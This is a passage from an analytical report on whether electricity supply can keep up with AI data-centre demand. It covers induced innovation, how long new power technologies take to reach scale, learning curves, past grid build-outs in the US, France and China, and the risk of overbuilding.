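Finding people to do the extra research may be the hardest part of speeding up invention. In *Induced innovation, inventors, and the energy transition*, Dugoua and Gerarden (2025) used patents to track how individual inventors responded to the price of natural gas. Higher gas prices make renewable and nuclear power more competitive, which makes improving them more profitable.

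Gas prices differ between countries because gas is hard to ship. The best natural experiment came from the United States, where drillers learned to extract gas from shale rock and prices fell sharply in 2009, while prices in most other regions did not. Inventors at companies that patented mainly in North America then had less reason to work on alternatives to gas. Using all the price differences, Dugoua and Gerarden's 2023 working paper estimated that a 10% higher gas price led the average clean technology inventor to produce about 5% more patents. The estimates based only on the shale boom were somewhat lower for the number of patents, but higher when the researchers gave more weight to frequently cited patents. This suggests that price changes people expect to last do more to encourage ambitious research.

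In the online appendix (2024) to their published paper, Dugoua and Gerarden calculate the effect of a lasting 54% rise in gas prices. They chose that figure because it equals a charge of $51 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the US government's estimate at the time of the damage a tonne does. Over ten years, patenting of renewable and nuclear technology would rise by 36%, or about 39,500 inventions. People who already had a patent in the field would supply 81% of the increase. First-time patent holders would supply 12%, and inventors who moved from fossil fuels or from outside energy would supply about 3% each.

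In ordinary times newcomers contribute far more. According to the working paper, people with no earlier clean-energy patent produced about half of all inventions in the field. They responded weakly to higher prices and, according to the appendix, more slowly. Energy inventors also specialize. On average only 10% of them worked on both clean and conventional technology, so a shortage of reactor designers is hard to fix by hiring boiler designers.

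The 36% estimate depends on the assumptions. In other versions of the same calculation, the number of extra inventions ranged from about 39,500 to 61,700, and the share from existing inventors from 81% down to 61%. An earlier version of the paper estimated a 26% increase. Popp's elasticity and lag would give an average increase of about 9% over ten years for the same price rise. One reason for the gap may be that gas competes directly with renewable and nuclear power, while Popp's estimate averages the effect of all energy prices on technologies as different as solar panels and steel casting.

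### From fuel prices to AI's demand

None of these studies covers the AI boom, and a fuel price shock differs from a rush to build data centres in ways that affect how much we can learn from the studies about the boom.

Patent counts measure research rather than energy supply. Popp points out that most patents have little commercial value, and even a valuable one may take decades to reach large-scale use. When he matched energy patents to 13 energy-intensive industries, new inventions accounted for about a third of the fall in energy use that followed a price rise. The rest came from companies using existing technology to replace energy with other inputs. *Explaining Long Run Changes in the Energy Intensity of the US Economy* argues that neither Popp nor Newell and colleagues showed that induced inventions lowered energy use across the economy, because they did not measure how energy prices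 affected other kinds of innovation, which may raise or lower energy use.

Much of this evidence is also about saving energy, so it applies most directly to AI companies' efforts to get more computing from each watt. Even there, a power shortage might speed up these gains less than expected, because chips were already becoming more efficient every year before anyone worried much about the grid, just as air conditioners would have improved without the oil crises.

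Higher gas prices hurt gas plants and help their competitors, so they push inventors towards alternatives. AI's demand for power helps every source, including gas. Turbine makers, whose orders have surged, have as much reason as reactor companies to spend on research, and they start with more engineers and customers. AI's demand could therefore improve existing machines before it produces new ones. Storage may also benefit less than the main estimates suggest. When Dugoua and Gerarden widened their definition of clean technology to include storage and smart grids, they found that inventors responded less to gas prices, probably because batteries do not compete with gas as directly as wind farms do.

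Two of Popp's technologies come closer to the AI case, because customers wanted them for reasons other than the price of energy. American utilities had built too many large power stations in the 1970s, and in the 1980s some wanted small units that they could add quickly, such as fuel cells. Successful applications for fuel-cell patents rose from 62 in 1981 to 81 in 1986, while energy prices fell and solar patents dropped from 220 to 45. Patents on burning waste for fuel rose from 44 in 1981 to 101 in 1990, as cities ran short of landfill space. Inventors evidently respond to customers who need power in a particular form, and AI companies need it soon and around the clock. But both fields are small, and the extra patents did not make either a major source of electricity.

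Some people doubt that demand can produce fundamentally new technology. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues in *Induced Innovation and Carbon Pricing* (2011) that higher prices spread existing technology and improve it gradually, but that companies consider radical ideas too risky to fund. It wants governments to pay for that research, in areas such as advanced batteries and nuclear power. The evidence on shale gas counts somewhat against this claim, because the price change had a larger effect on highly cited patents than on ordinary ones, though a highly cited patent is not necessarily a radical one. AI companies also differ from the firms ITIF had in mind, since they are rich enough to pay for risky projects themselves if they expect to need the power.

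Inventors and their employers respond more to changes in energy prices and demand that they expect to last. A new reactor design is worth developing only if customers will still want it in the 2030s. Investors disagree about how long AI spending will continue, and a developer who suspects a bubble will sell as many existing turbines as possible and postpone research.

Inventions prompted by the AI boom are unlikely to supply much power by 2030, even if the response is strong. In the survey evidence that Dugoua and Gerarden cite, the research behind an average patent takes less than two years, and 80 to 90% of patents take three years or less. Projects started in response to demand in 2026 would mostly lead to patents by 2029, and companies would then have to build and test a plant before they could sell many.

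Inventions spurred by higher energy prices and demand could matter more by the mid-2030s, though how much may depend on the number of qualified people. Dugoua and Gerarden warn that their estimates are too high if each additional inventor is harder to find than the last. That would be a bigger problem in a boom much larger than the price changes they studied. All of these estimates come from a time when people did all the inventing. If AI systems could do much of the design work, the shortage of specialists would ease, but engineers would still need to build prototypes and run them long enough to trust them.

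## How long do new energy technologies take to reach large scale?

A patented design still has to become a working machine, then a product companies can sell, and finally one they can make cheaply in bulk. Most of the power technologies that reached that last stage took about four decades. Wind power is a useful example because Denmark was the first large market for modern turbines, and several researchers have dated the technology's development there.

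### Wind turbines in Denmark

Inventors were generating electricity from wind in the 1880s, but no lasting industry followed. The modern Danish design goes back to a turbine built at Gedser in 1957. Danish manufacturers began selling turbines in series only in 1977, and their first models had a capacity of 26 kW. By 1987 they had built more than 1,400 turbines, according to *Historical Diffusion and Growth of Energy Technologies* (Wilson 2012). Turbine sizes grew slowly until 1997, but in about five years after that, the largest model from Vestas, the leading manufacturer, went from 0.7 MW to 3 MW.

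Researchers call the early period of small and varied machines the *formative phase*. Small units are useful in this phase because a bad design costs little to scrap, and because engineers find faults sooner with many machines in many places than with a few large ones. Wilson measured the phase from the first commercial unit until new units reached a tenth of the largest size ever built. Hydropower took about 40 years and 3,500 units to reach that point, and coal power took about 50 years and more than 775 units. The largest steam turbines in coal plants then grew from 300 MW to 1,300 MW between 1955 and 1973.

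Attempts to skip this phase have gone badly. Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands put early effort into large wind turbines to capture economies of scale, and none of those programmes produced a lasting industry.

### Four decades for a typical power technology

The broadest measurement of the whole path is in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018), which covers 13 successful innovations, from the car to the LED light. It measures the time from the first laboratory test of a prototype until the technology reached 20% of its peak use, usually in a country that adopted it early. If use was still growing, the study treats the latest figure as the peak.

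Across 13 technologies, the median time from invention to widespread use was 32 years, ranging from 20 years for the flat-screen television to 69 for the car. The four electricity technologies took 39 to 55 years, with a median of 24 years from invention to the first commercial unit and 19 from there to widespread use. The median for the other nine technologies was 27 years.

*Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies* (Bento and Wilson, 2016) covers only the early phase of 16 technologies, from the first commercial sale that led to regular production until the technology reached 2.5% of its potential market. This phase lasted 22 years on average, ranging from 4 years for a method of refining oil to 85 for the stationary steam engine. More recent technologies were not clearly faster than older ones.

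| Technology | Invention to widespread use (Gross and colleagues) | Regular production to 2.5% of the market (Bento and Wilson) | Units built before sizes grew (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 40 years (Denmark) | 15 years | More than 1,400 |
| Nuclear | 39 years (France) | 13 years | 25 |
| Gas | 46 years (combined-cycle plants, UK) | 25 years (all gas plants) | More than 400 |
| Coal | No estimate | 9 years | More than 775 |
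| Solar panels | 55 years (Germany) | No estimate | No estimate |

On these figures, a power technology invented today probably wouldn't help power AI before the 2050s. One that sold its first commercial unit in 2028 would reach widespread use around 2047 if it took the median time. But a technology could help AI companies well before it reached widespread use, which usually means far more than the few tens of gigawatts that would matter to them.

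AI demand also removes some of the usual reasons for delay. Gross and colleagues suggest that power technologies spread slowly partly because power plants last for decades, so utilities rarely need to replace them. Customers also see no benefit from a new kind of plant, because the electricity is the same. AI companies need additional power rather than replacements for old plants, and they care how soon it arrives.

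The Second World War may be the best historical parallel. Three of the shortest early phases in Bento and Wilson's sample belonged to very large and complex technologies, namely the oil-refining method (4 years), jet airliners (7 years) and nuclear power (13 years). Bento and Wilson link all three to the war, when military buyers cared little about price, governments paid for development and companies shared their patents. Like those buyers, AI companies are willing to pay for speed, but they are less likely to share patents and have to satisfy regulators that wartime projects could largely ignore.

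### The technologies that failed

Both studies covered only technologies that succeeded, so their figures are too optimistic as a guide to a new design, because many designs never reach the market. If at least half of all candidates fail, the median time to widespread use across all of them is infinite. Bento and Wilson mention two American attempts to hurry a technology to market that failed in the early 1980s: the breeder reactor, which makes new nuclear fuel as it runs, and synthetic fuel made from coal.

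The choice of end point is also a problem, because a technology that grows quickly will always seem to have become widespread recently. Gross and colleagues judged that solar capacity in Germany reached 20% of its peak in 2009, 55 years after the invention of the silicon cell. By the same rule, solar worldwide reached 20% of its present capacity only around 2019, 65 years after the invention. That date will move later if solar keeps growing.

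The start date is just as debatable. Scientists observed in the 1870s that light produces a current in selenium, and counting from then would add about eight decades to solar's total. These studies can therefore show that power technologies take decades to reach large scale, but a difference of a few years between two technologies means little.

Some of the successful technologies may also have grown slowly because nobody needed them urgently. This would bias the record in the opposite direction, so the record could exaggerate how long a technology would take if rich customers were waiting for it. The histories of individual technologies help to show how much demand can speed up growth.

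### Wright's law

Demand can speed up a technology mainly by making it cheaper. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of an aircraft fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many products. *Wright's law* expresses it as:

*cost = C₀ × (X ÷ X₀)^(−b)*

Here *X* is cumulative production, which is everything made so far. *C₀* is the cost when cumulative production was *X₀*, and *b* sets how quickly the cost falls. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the percentage saved per doubling, known as the *learning rate*, is:

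*learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)*

Solar panels have had a learning rate of about 20% since the 1970s, which corresponds to a *b* of 0.322.

Suppose AI companies bought 100 GW of solar panels that nobody would otherwise have bought. The world had nearly 3,000 GW at the end of 2025, according to *Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (2026) from IEA PVPS, an IEA research programme on solar power, so the purchase would raise the total by about 3.4%. If panel prices fall 20% each time total capacity doubles, this would lower them by about 1.1%. IRENA's *Renewable energy highlights* (2026) gives a lower total of 2,397 GW, which would make the fall 1.3%. Either way, AI would have almost no effect on the technology. The world installed 698 GW in 2025, so 100 GW is less than eight weeks of installations at that rate.

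Now suppose the companies spent their money on a new type of reactor instead. If each unit produces 0.3 GW, the first 10 GW would take cumulative production from one unit to about 33, which is just over five doublings. The effect on cost depends on the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Cost of a unit after 10 GW, compared with the first |
|---|---|
| 20% | 68% lower |
| 10% | 41% lower |
| 0% | The same |
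| −10% | 62% higher |

At the same learning rate, a tenth as much capacity would cut the reactor's cost about 60 times as much as the solar panel's. AI demand can therefore lower the costs of young technologies far more than those of mature ones. But young technologies start with almost no installed capacity. Yearly solar installations rose from 17 GW in 2010 to 698 GW in 2025, according to de l'Epine (2026), in *14th Snapshot of Global PV Markets*, or growth of about 28% a year. If the first reactor opened in 2030 and yearly additions then grew as fast as solar's did, total reactor capacity would pass 10 GW in 2039, but the largest AI training run may need that much by 2030.

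A company could get all 33 reactors much sooner by ordering them at once. But the builders would then start the last reactor before finishing the first, and would repeat the first reactor's mistakes in the other 32. Buyers of a young technology have to choose between getting a lot of it quickly and waiting for it to improve.

Wright's law is also weaker evidence that demand lowers costs than it appears, because it describes a correlation. Lower prices also lead people to buy more, and some improvements would have come with time and research even if sales had been flat. To find out how much demand contributed, researchers have to look at what made a product cheaper.

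### Solar panels

Bell Laboratories made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954 and used solar panels to power telephone lines in Georgia a year later. For decades afterwards, the main customers were those with no cheaper option, such as satellite builders. Gross and colleagues date the first commercial supply of solar power to a grid to 1991, in Germany. Solar power began to grow on a mass scale after governments started subsidising it, for example through *feed-in tariffs*, which guarantee solar owners a price for their electricity.

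The cost of making solar panels, in 2015 dollars, fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) calculated how much different changes contributed to this fall. They added up the costs of silicon, other materials, and items that depend on factory size, such as labour and machinery, then divided the total by the panel's power output and by the share of panels made without faults. Using data for the three years, they calculated the contribution of each change.

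No single change caused most of the fall in the cost of solar panels. The share of sunlight that panels turn into electricity rose from 8% to 15.2%, which accounted for 23% of the fall. Cheaper materials other than silicon contributed 21%, cheaper silicon 16% and using less silicon 14%. Larger factories contributed 8% of the fall between 1980 and 2001, but 36% from 2001 to 2012, when a typical factory's yearly output grew from 13 MW to 1,000 MW. In the model, a factory ten times as large spends 46% less per panel on labour, electricity and equipment.

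Kavlak and colleagues then sorted these changes by cause. Research and development accounted for 59% of the fall in cost, and economies of scale for 22%. *Learning by doing*, which they defined as small improvements from repeating the same manufacturing work, accounted for only 7%. Buyers therefore made panels cheaper mostly by giving companies a reason to build bigger factories and pay for research.

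Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies that enlarged the market caused about 60% of the fall in solar's cost. This assumes that companies paid for half of the research and that their research was as productive as the government's. If company research had achieved nothing, which is unlikely, the figure would still be about a third. Developments in other industries may have caused up to 23% of the fall, and until the mid-2000s the solar industry made most of its cells from silicon wafers that chipmakers had rejected.

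Solar shows that sustained demand can transform a technology, but governments in several countries had to pay above the market price for many years. A cost decline from $29.07 to $1.08 requires nearly 15 doublings of production at a 20% learning rate. Panels are now so cheap that manufacturers struggle to find enough profitable customers. PV Tech reports that many leading Chinese manufacturers have been losing money and that the trade association SolarPower Europe expects yearly installations to shrink in 2026. AI companies can buy as many panels as they want, but their orders will do little to improve the technology.

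### Lithium-ion batteries

Lithium-ion batteries reached large scale faster. Gross and colleagues date the invention to 1979, the first commercial sales to 1991 and widespread use in consumer products to 2006, 27 years in all. Sony sold the first ones for its video cameras. Makers of portable electronics would pay a high price per unit of stored energy because a lighter battery made a better product and each device needed only a small one.

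Sales in that early market paid for the factories and research that later made the batteries cheap enough for cars, and the much larger car market then made them cheap enough for power grids. At a learning rate of 20%, the 98.8% fall in battery prices between 1990 and 2024 would take almost 20 doublings of cumulative production, or nearly a million-fold increase. Production can grow that much only if it starts out tiny, so a small group of customers willing to pay a high price can be very important at the beginning.

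Much of the progress in grid batteries therefore came from people who wanted batteries for other uses. AI companies could similarly help develop batteries that last for days, or new reactors, by paying extra for the first units, as camera makers did for earlier batteries. But Sony's customers could buy a battery the size of a finger, while the smallest useful order for a power plant costs many millions of dollars. Batteries also had a succession of larger markets to move into, which a reactor designed for data centres may lack if AI spending falls.

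### Combined-cycle gas turbines

A *combined-cycle* plant burns gas in a turbine and uses the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. It gets more electricity from the same fuel than either turbine could alone. Gross and colleagues date the invention to 1949. Manufacturers sold the first large plants (over 100 MW) in Japan and France in 1970. But from 1975 to 1990, European rules restricted the use of natural gas to generate electricity, and Britain had no commercial combined-cycle plants.

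When the restriction ended, Britain had just opened its electricity industry to competition, and new companies rushed to build gas plants. The technology reached 20% of its peak British capacity by 1995, five years after its introduction. The 46 years from invention are a poor guide to how fast companies could have built these plants, because a legal obstacle accounted for 15 of those years.

British companies were also buying a machine that manufacturers had already refined for other buyers. Both kinds of turbine had been in use for decades, and the plants connected to an existing grid. Wilson found that energy technologies generally spread faster in later markets than in the first one, but often reach a smaller share there.

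This helps explain a disagreement about how fast energy systems can change. The energy scholar Benjamin Sovacool has argued that they can change quickly, citing cases such as nuclear power in France. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016), in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, replied that the quick cases mostly involved new technology that directly replaced an older one, had already matured in another market or brought large benefits to its users. Britain's gas boom and AI companies' orders for gas turbines both fit this description. Demand can spread a mature technology within about five years if factories can keep up and the law allows it.

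### Nuclear power

Nuclear power had the strongest early demand of any power technology and the shortest experimental period for its size. The first commercial reactor in Wilson's data opened in 1956 with a capacity of 50 MW. The largest new reactors were five times as big within a decade, after builders had completed only about 25 reactors. Utilities wanted big reactors because they expected to spread the high cost of each one over more electricity.

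In the United States and France, later reactors cost more per kilowatt than earlier ones, even after adjusting for inflation. Wilson argues that rapid growth in size made reactors more complex, which helped cancel out economies of scale and halt the industry's growth in the late 1970s. Other explanations include stricter safety rules, which forced builders to change designs during construction, and high interest rates on projects that took many years. These problems probably made one another worse, since a complex reactor takes longer to build and gives regulators more to change. South Korea, which built a long series of similar reactors, reported falling costs, so rising costs are not inevitable.

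Wright's law assumes that each unit is an improved copy of the last. If every reactor is partly a new design, builders can have decades of experience and still be making most things for the first time. AI companies could repeat this problem by backing too many designs at once. In the earlier example, building 10 GW of one reactor type cut its cost by 68% at a 20% learning rate. If buyers split the same 10 GW equally among five types, each type would have fewer than seven units and its cost would fall by 46%.

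Concentrating on one design is also risky, because buyers may pick a bad one. The formative phase is partly a time to find out which designs work, and nuclear power largely skipped it.

### Do small, modular units spread faster?

Many reactor and storage companies plan to make small, identical units in factories, hoping to follow the path of solar panels and batteries. The evidence for this strategy is mixed. *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compared a wide range of energy technologies, from light bulbs to power stations. Technologies with a lower cost per unit went from 1% to 50% of their market faster, and those with smaller units had higher learning rates. Across 350 power projects, larger nuclear, hydroelectric and fossil-fuel plants tended to have worse cost overruns, but larger solar and wind farms had smaller ones, probably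 because builders were repeating the same task.

Unit cost explained only 22% of the variation in how fast technologies spread, and unit size explained only 33% of the variation in learning rates. Nuclear power, with a negative learning rate, was one outlier. Cars were another, because they are fairly small but spread slowly, as they needed roads and changes in how people lived. Many of the small technologies are also consumer products, which differ from power plants in more ways than size.

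Bento and Wilson found no such advantage in the early phase. Technologies with units below 1 MW spent an average of 24 years in it, compared with 22 for larger ones, though the larger group includes technologies that the war sped up. Being a direct substitute for something people already used did seem to help. Such technologies averaged 17 years, while those that needed new infrastructure or habits averaged 31. The sample was so small that this difference could easily be chance, but it makes sense, and it would favour new power plants that can use existing grids.

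The two findings are compatible because one covers the years before a technology takes off and the other mostly the years after. Small units may not shorten the search for a working design, but they may let companies copy that design faster once they have it.

A 300 MW small modular reactor has roughly a quarter to a third of the capacity of a large modern reactor, but 750,000 times that of a 400-watt solar panel. A solar factory can try a change on thousands of panels in a week, while a reactor company may wait years to see the result of one change. Reactor companies could come closest to this by building many of the components in factories and changing the design as little as possible from one unit to the next.

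## How fast has electricity supply grown in past build-outs?

New energy technologies have taken decades to reach large scale, so most of the power AI gets by 2030 will come from kinds of plant that engineers already know how to build. Countries have sometimes built such plants very quickly. The simplest measure of their speed is growth in *generating capacity*, the most power all a country's plants could produce at once. Dividing each year's growth by existing capacity makes countries of different sizes comparable.

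### The United States from 1950 to 1975

According to the US Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2026), US generating capacity rose from 69 GW in 1950 to 491 GW in 1975. That is an average of 17 GW or 8.2% a year, enough to double capacity about every nine years. The yearly increase grew from 9 GW in the early 1950s to 31 GW in the early 1970s.

Utilities built this fast because they were confident of selling the power. Demand rose 7.3% a year in the 1960s (EIA, *Most electric generating capacity additions in the last decade were natural gas-fired*, 2011), and plant owners could rely on sales growing as people bought more appliances (EIA, *Demand trends, prices, and policies drive recent electric generation capacity additions*, 2016). Most of the largest utilities also ran the whole system in their territory, from the power plants to the customers' connections. The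 company that planned a plant therefore also planned the lines it needed, and the plant did not have to wait in a separate queue to connect.

Demand growth then slowed to 4.7% a year in the 1970s and 2.9% in the 1980s. Utilities had already started building plants for faster growth, and the resulting surplus capacity was one reason they built much less in the 1980s.

### France after 1974

France decided in 1973 and 1974 to build a large fleet of nuclear reactors. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *France*, total capacity rose from 45 GW in 1974 to 104 GW in 1990, or 5.4% a year, while nuclear capacity rose from 3 to 56 GW. In 1980 and 1981 alone, France connected 15 reactors with a combined capacity of 13.6 GW, about a fifth of its total capacity in 1980.

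The French nuclear programme had one buyer, the state utility EDF, and one reactor supplier, Framatome. Framatome built 34 reactors of nearly the same size (880 to 915 MW), so its workers could apply what they learned on earlier reactors to later ones. The 15 reactors connected to the grid in 1980 and 1981 took about four to six years from the start of construction to first power. Even with the government's full support, no reactor whose construction began in 1974 or later supplied the grid before 1979.

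*Nuclear Power*, by Global Chance, a French group opposed to the country's nuclear programme, argues that France built too many plants because forecasts of electricity demand were unrealistic. The IAEA's figures give this some support. In 1980, French plants produced 14 TWh more than the country consumed, and by 1990 the gap was 72 TWh. Some of that gap was power lost on the lines or used by the plants, but France exported much of the rest.

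### The American gas boom

US generating capacity grew from 786 GW at the end of 1999 to 963 GW at the end of 2004, according to EIA's *Annual Energy Review 2011*. That is an average of 35 GW, or 4.1%, a year, and gas plants accounted for nearly all of the growth. Growth peaked in 2002 at 57 GW, or 6.7%.

The boom began when spare capacity was shrinking. EIA's *Electric Power Annual 2002* (2003) shows that the *capacity margin*, the share of available capacity left over at the summer peak, fell from 20.9% in 1991 to 14.3% in 1998. Regulators had also opened parts of the industry to competition, which allowed independent companies to build plants and sell the output. These companies preferred gas plants because they were cheap, quick to build and fairly easy to find sites for. EIA's *Recent mix of electric generating capacity additions more diverse* (2011) adds that the country already had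 ample gas and a growing pipeline network.

### China in 2024 and 2025

China connected 429 GW of new plants in 2024, 83% of it wind and solar, according to an analyst quoted by the Delaware Valley Journal. That was about 15% of its capacity at the start of the year. In 2025 total capacity rose another 16.1%, to 3,890 GW, according to official data in Xinhua's *Solar leads growth in China's power generation capacity* (2026), which implies growth of about 540 GW. Solar contributed 315 GW and wind 119 GW, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026).

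China's State Council reports that solar and wind made up 47.3% of the country's generating capacity at the end of 2025 but supplied only 22% of the year's electricity. On those figures, a gigawatt of solar or wind produces about a third as much electricity as a gigawatt of other capacity. Weighting the new plants accordingly cuts China's capacity growth in 2025 from 16% to roughly 10%, still faster than the American average between 1950 and 1975.

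China has more solar factories than its manufacturers can keep busy, and state-owned companies run its grid. Developers also hurried to finish projects before June 2025, when the government stopped guaranteeing fixed prices to new wind and solar farms. Growth has since slowed. Capacity reached 4,010 GW at the end of May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's installed power generation capacity exceeds 4 billion kilowatts* (2026). It grew by an average of 24 GW a month in the first five months of 2026, compared with 45 GW a month in 2025. But developers finish many projects in December, so the average for the full year may be higher.

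### What AI would require of the American system

If AI capacity keeps growing as fast as recent chip sales imply, American AI data centres will go from about 15 GW at the end of 2025 to 108 GW at the end of 2029, an increase of 23 GW a year. Grids also need spare plants for breakdowns and heat waves. With the 16.4% capacity margin of 2002, each gigawatt of demand requires about 1.2 GW of plants, so AI would need about 28 GW of new plants a year.

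The last column of the table applies each growth rate to the 1,279 GW that the United States had at the end of 2025.

| Build-out | Growth per year | Share of existing capacity | Same rate in the US today |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1950–1975 | 17 GW | 8.2% | 105 GW a year |
| France, 1974–1990 | 3.7 GW | 5.4% | 69 GW a year |
| United States, 1999–2004 | 35 GW | 4.1% | 53 GW a year |
| China, 2024 | 429 GW | About 15% | About 190 GW a year |
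| China, 2025 | About 540 GW | 16.1% | 206 GW a year |
| Needed for American AI, 2026–2029 | 28 GW | 2.2% | 28 GW a year |

To meet AI's demand, electricity supply needs to grow only about half as fast as it did during the gas boom. US capacity matched the boom's average growth rate in 2025, when it grew by 50 GW, or 4.1%. But 28 GW of that was solar and 16 GW was batteries, which store electricity rather than generate it. The combined capacity of nuclear and fossil-fuel plants, which can provide *firm power* (electricity at any hour in any weather), grew by less than 1 GW.

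Data centres also run day and night, so they use more energy per gigawatt than most customers. At 70% of full power, an extra 93 GW would use about 570 TWh a year by the end of 2029. Supplying all of that from solar would take about 224 GW of panels, if they averaged 29% of their maximum output, as American solar farms did in 2015. That is 56 GW a year, twice the 2025 rate, not counting the batteries needed at night.

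AI alone would raise American electricity use by about 3.3% a year. This is less than half the growth rate of the 1960s, but the economy is much larger now, so the absolute increase would be greater, at about 140 TWh a year. Ritchie calculates in *How unprecedented is power demand growth in the United States?* that American generation grew by about 40 TWh a year in the 1950s and 1960s and by closer to 100 TWh a year from the 1970s to the 1990s. Most of AI's increase would come late in the period, since on a trend of 64% a year its demand would grow by 42 GW in 2029 alone.

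Meeting demand in the mid-2030s would be much harder. If AI data centres used more electricity in 2035 than all American customers buy today, as Horton's extrapolation implies, total US use would at least double within ten years. Supply would have to grow by at least 7% a year, about as fast as in the 1960s but from a base several times larger.

### The bust after 2002

American power companies finished about 54 GW of new plants in 2002. Supply grew by almost 7% that year and demand by only 2.8%, according to FMLink's *Power plant construction hits record year despite utility financial problems* (2003), so power prices fell in many regions and producers struggled. NS Energy reported that companies cancelled or postponed more than 175 GW of other projects that year. Total US capacity grew by about that much between 1999 and 2004.

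The new plants were also underused. Owners had expected combined-cycle plants to run 50 to 70% of the time, but in 2003 they ran about 34%. Gas prices rose sharply until 2008, which made coal and nuclear plants cheaper to run by comparison. From 2005 to 2010, the industry added only 12 to 21 GW a year.

Turbine makers suffered too, with cancelled orders, unsold machines, empty factory space and layoffs, according to Semafor. For the next 20 years, American orders for large gas turbines averaged less than 10 GW a year. They then jumped to 51 GW in 2025 (Luckow 2026, *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle*). A manufacturer that built enough factories to meet the 2025 rate would have most of them idle if orders returned to the old average.

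Manufacturers therefore have reason to expand cautiously. Luckow estimates that their plans would raise worldwide output by about 30% by 2030. Electrical Contractor reports that buyers ordered 110 GW in 2025, while factories can make only 60 to 70 GW a year. Even after the expansion, annual output would be lower than 2025's orders. Manufacturers lose little by moving slowly, because customers with no alternative will wait or pay more.

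### The forecast that computers would use half the grid

In a May 1999 *Forbes* article, "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", Peter Huber and Mark Mills estimated that the internet used 8% of American electricity and that all computers and related equipment used 13%. They thought it reasonable to expect that "half of the electric grid will be powering the digital-Internet economy" within ten years. Later accounts often give the forecast date as 2020. Mills had prepared the underlying analysis for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal industry association.

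The estimate of current use was already wrong. Huber and Mills assumed that a PC and its accessories drew 1,000 watts and that people were online 12 hours a week, which they said came to about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year. Their figures actually multiply to 624. The wattage was a much larger error. Berkeley Lab scientists and others pointed out in a letter to *Forbes*, reprinted with the article in Mills and Lovins (1999), *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*, that a PC and monitor drew 150 to 200 watts. They also said that Huber and Mills had counted twice as many office PCs as existed.

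Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, estimated that all office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3% of US electricity, including the electricity used to make it. US electricity sales had also grown more slowly since 1995 than in the decade before, even though internet use had grown very rapidly.

The 8% figure spread anyway. George W. Bush repeated it while running for president, and Bryce found it in reports by investment banks and gas companies. By 2010, data centres used about 2% of American electricity, according to NASEO, the association of state energy officials.

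The forecast may have contributed to the gas boom by encouraging investors, but the EIA attributes the boom to cheap plants, available gas and competition, and does not mention computers. Huber and Mills had also called for more coal, but American coal capacity fell slightly between 1999 and 2004.

### Lovins's warning of another overbuild

Amory Lovins, a co-founder of the energy research group RMI and one of the forecast's first critics, thinks the same thing is happening with AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (2025), he warned that companies might waste hundreds of billions of dollars on power plants for data centres that never open or never pay their bills.

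A data centre takes about two years to build and a gas plant takes four to six years or more, so investors have to commit money to the plant before anyone knows whether the data centre will be built. The plant then needs 20 to 30 years of customers to pay for itself. Requests for power also far exceed real demand. Asking a utility for power is usually free, so developers apply in several places for one project, and landowners apply in the hope of selling their sites. Lovins cites an estimate by a former Microsoft energy executive that only 15 GW of the 80 to 90 GW requested from AEP, a large utility, was likely to be real.

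Utilities have also tended to overestimate future demand. An RMI review found that from 2006 to 2023, their five-year forecasts were too high by 8% on average and their ten-year forecasts by 17%.

Lovins exaggerates some of the history. He puts new gas capacity in 2002 and 2003 at 140 GW, but the EIA's figures show an increase of about 103 GW. He has also long advocated efficiency and renewable energy, which he recommends as the answer to AI's needs. The main weakness of his warning is that it relies on efficiency gains. He expects the energy needed for a given AI task to fall by about 75% a year. That is close to what Epoch AI's estimates for chips and algorithms together imply, but developers have used the savings for larger models and more users.

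The best precedent for Lovins's view is the 2010s. Between 2010 and 2018, data centres' computing output grew by 550%, or about 26% a year, but their electricity use grew by only 6% in total because efficiency improved almost as fast. AI computing has grown far faster than chips' efficiency, so efficiency gains could nearly offset its growth only if that growth slowed dramatically.

### Contracts and payments

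People who reject the comparison with 1999 say that today's buyers have signed contracts and paid money, whereas Huber and Mills had only a forecast. The evidence for these orders is strong. S&P Global reports that Siemens Energy, one of the main turbine makers, has sold its production through 2028 and sees no sign of a slowdown. Only about 25% of its turbine orders are linked to data centres (Bigica 2026, *The Gigawatt Era*), so it could lose many of those customers and still have plenty of work.

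Contracts did not prevent the last bust, however, because companies cancelled their turbine orders when power prices fell. The main difference now is the customers. Many of the plants built around 2000 belonged to independent producers that depended on selling power at high prices. The largest technology companies have far more money, and in March 2025 the seven biggest were worth nearly five times as much as the hundred biggest shareholder-owned American utilities combined.

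Data-centre developers' wealth protects a power supplier only if they have promised to pay. A utility that builds a plant for data centres it expects may have no such promise, and its other customers could have to pay for the plant. Lovins proposes that regulators make developers guarantee their payments and back the guarantee with bonds or insurance. A deposit on a turbine gives even less protection, because it compensates the manufacturer for a cancelled order but does not ensure that anyone will use the finished plant.

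An overbuild would hurt investors and perhaps households, but it would make power easier for AI developers to get. Demand took a decade or two to catch up with the surplus left by the gas boom, and many of the plants built then still supply the grid that data centres use. Scaling would suffer more if turbine makers and utilities built too little for fear of repeating 2002.

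## How much will AI companies pay to get power sooner?

Turbine makers and utilities fear building too much, but AI companies have an unusual reason to accept high prices. Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre, and a year's delay can cost the owner more than many years of electricity bills.

### Electricity's share of the cost

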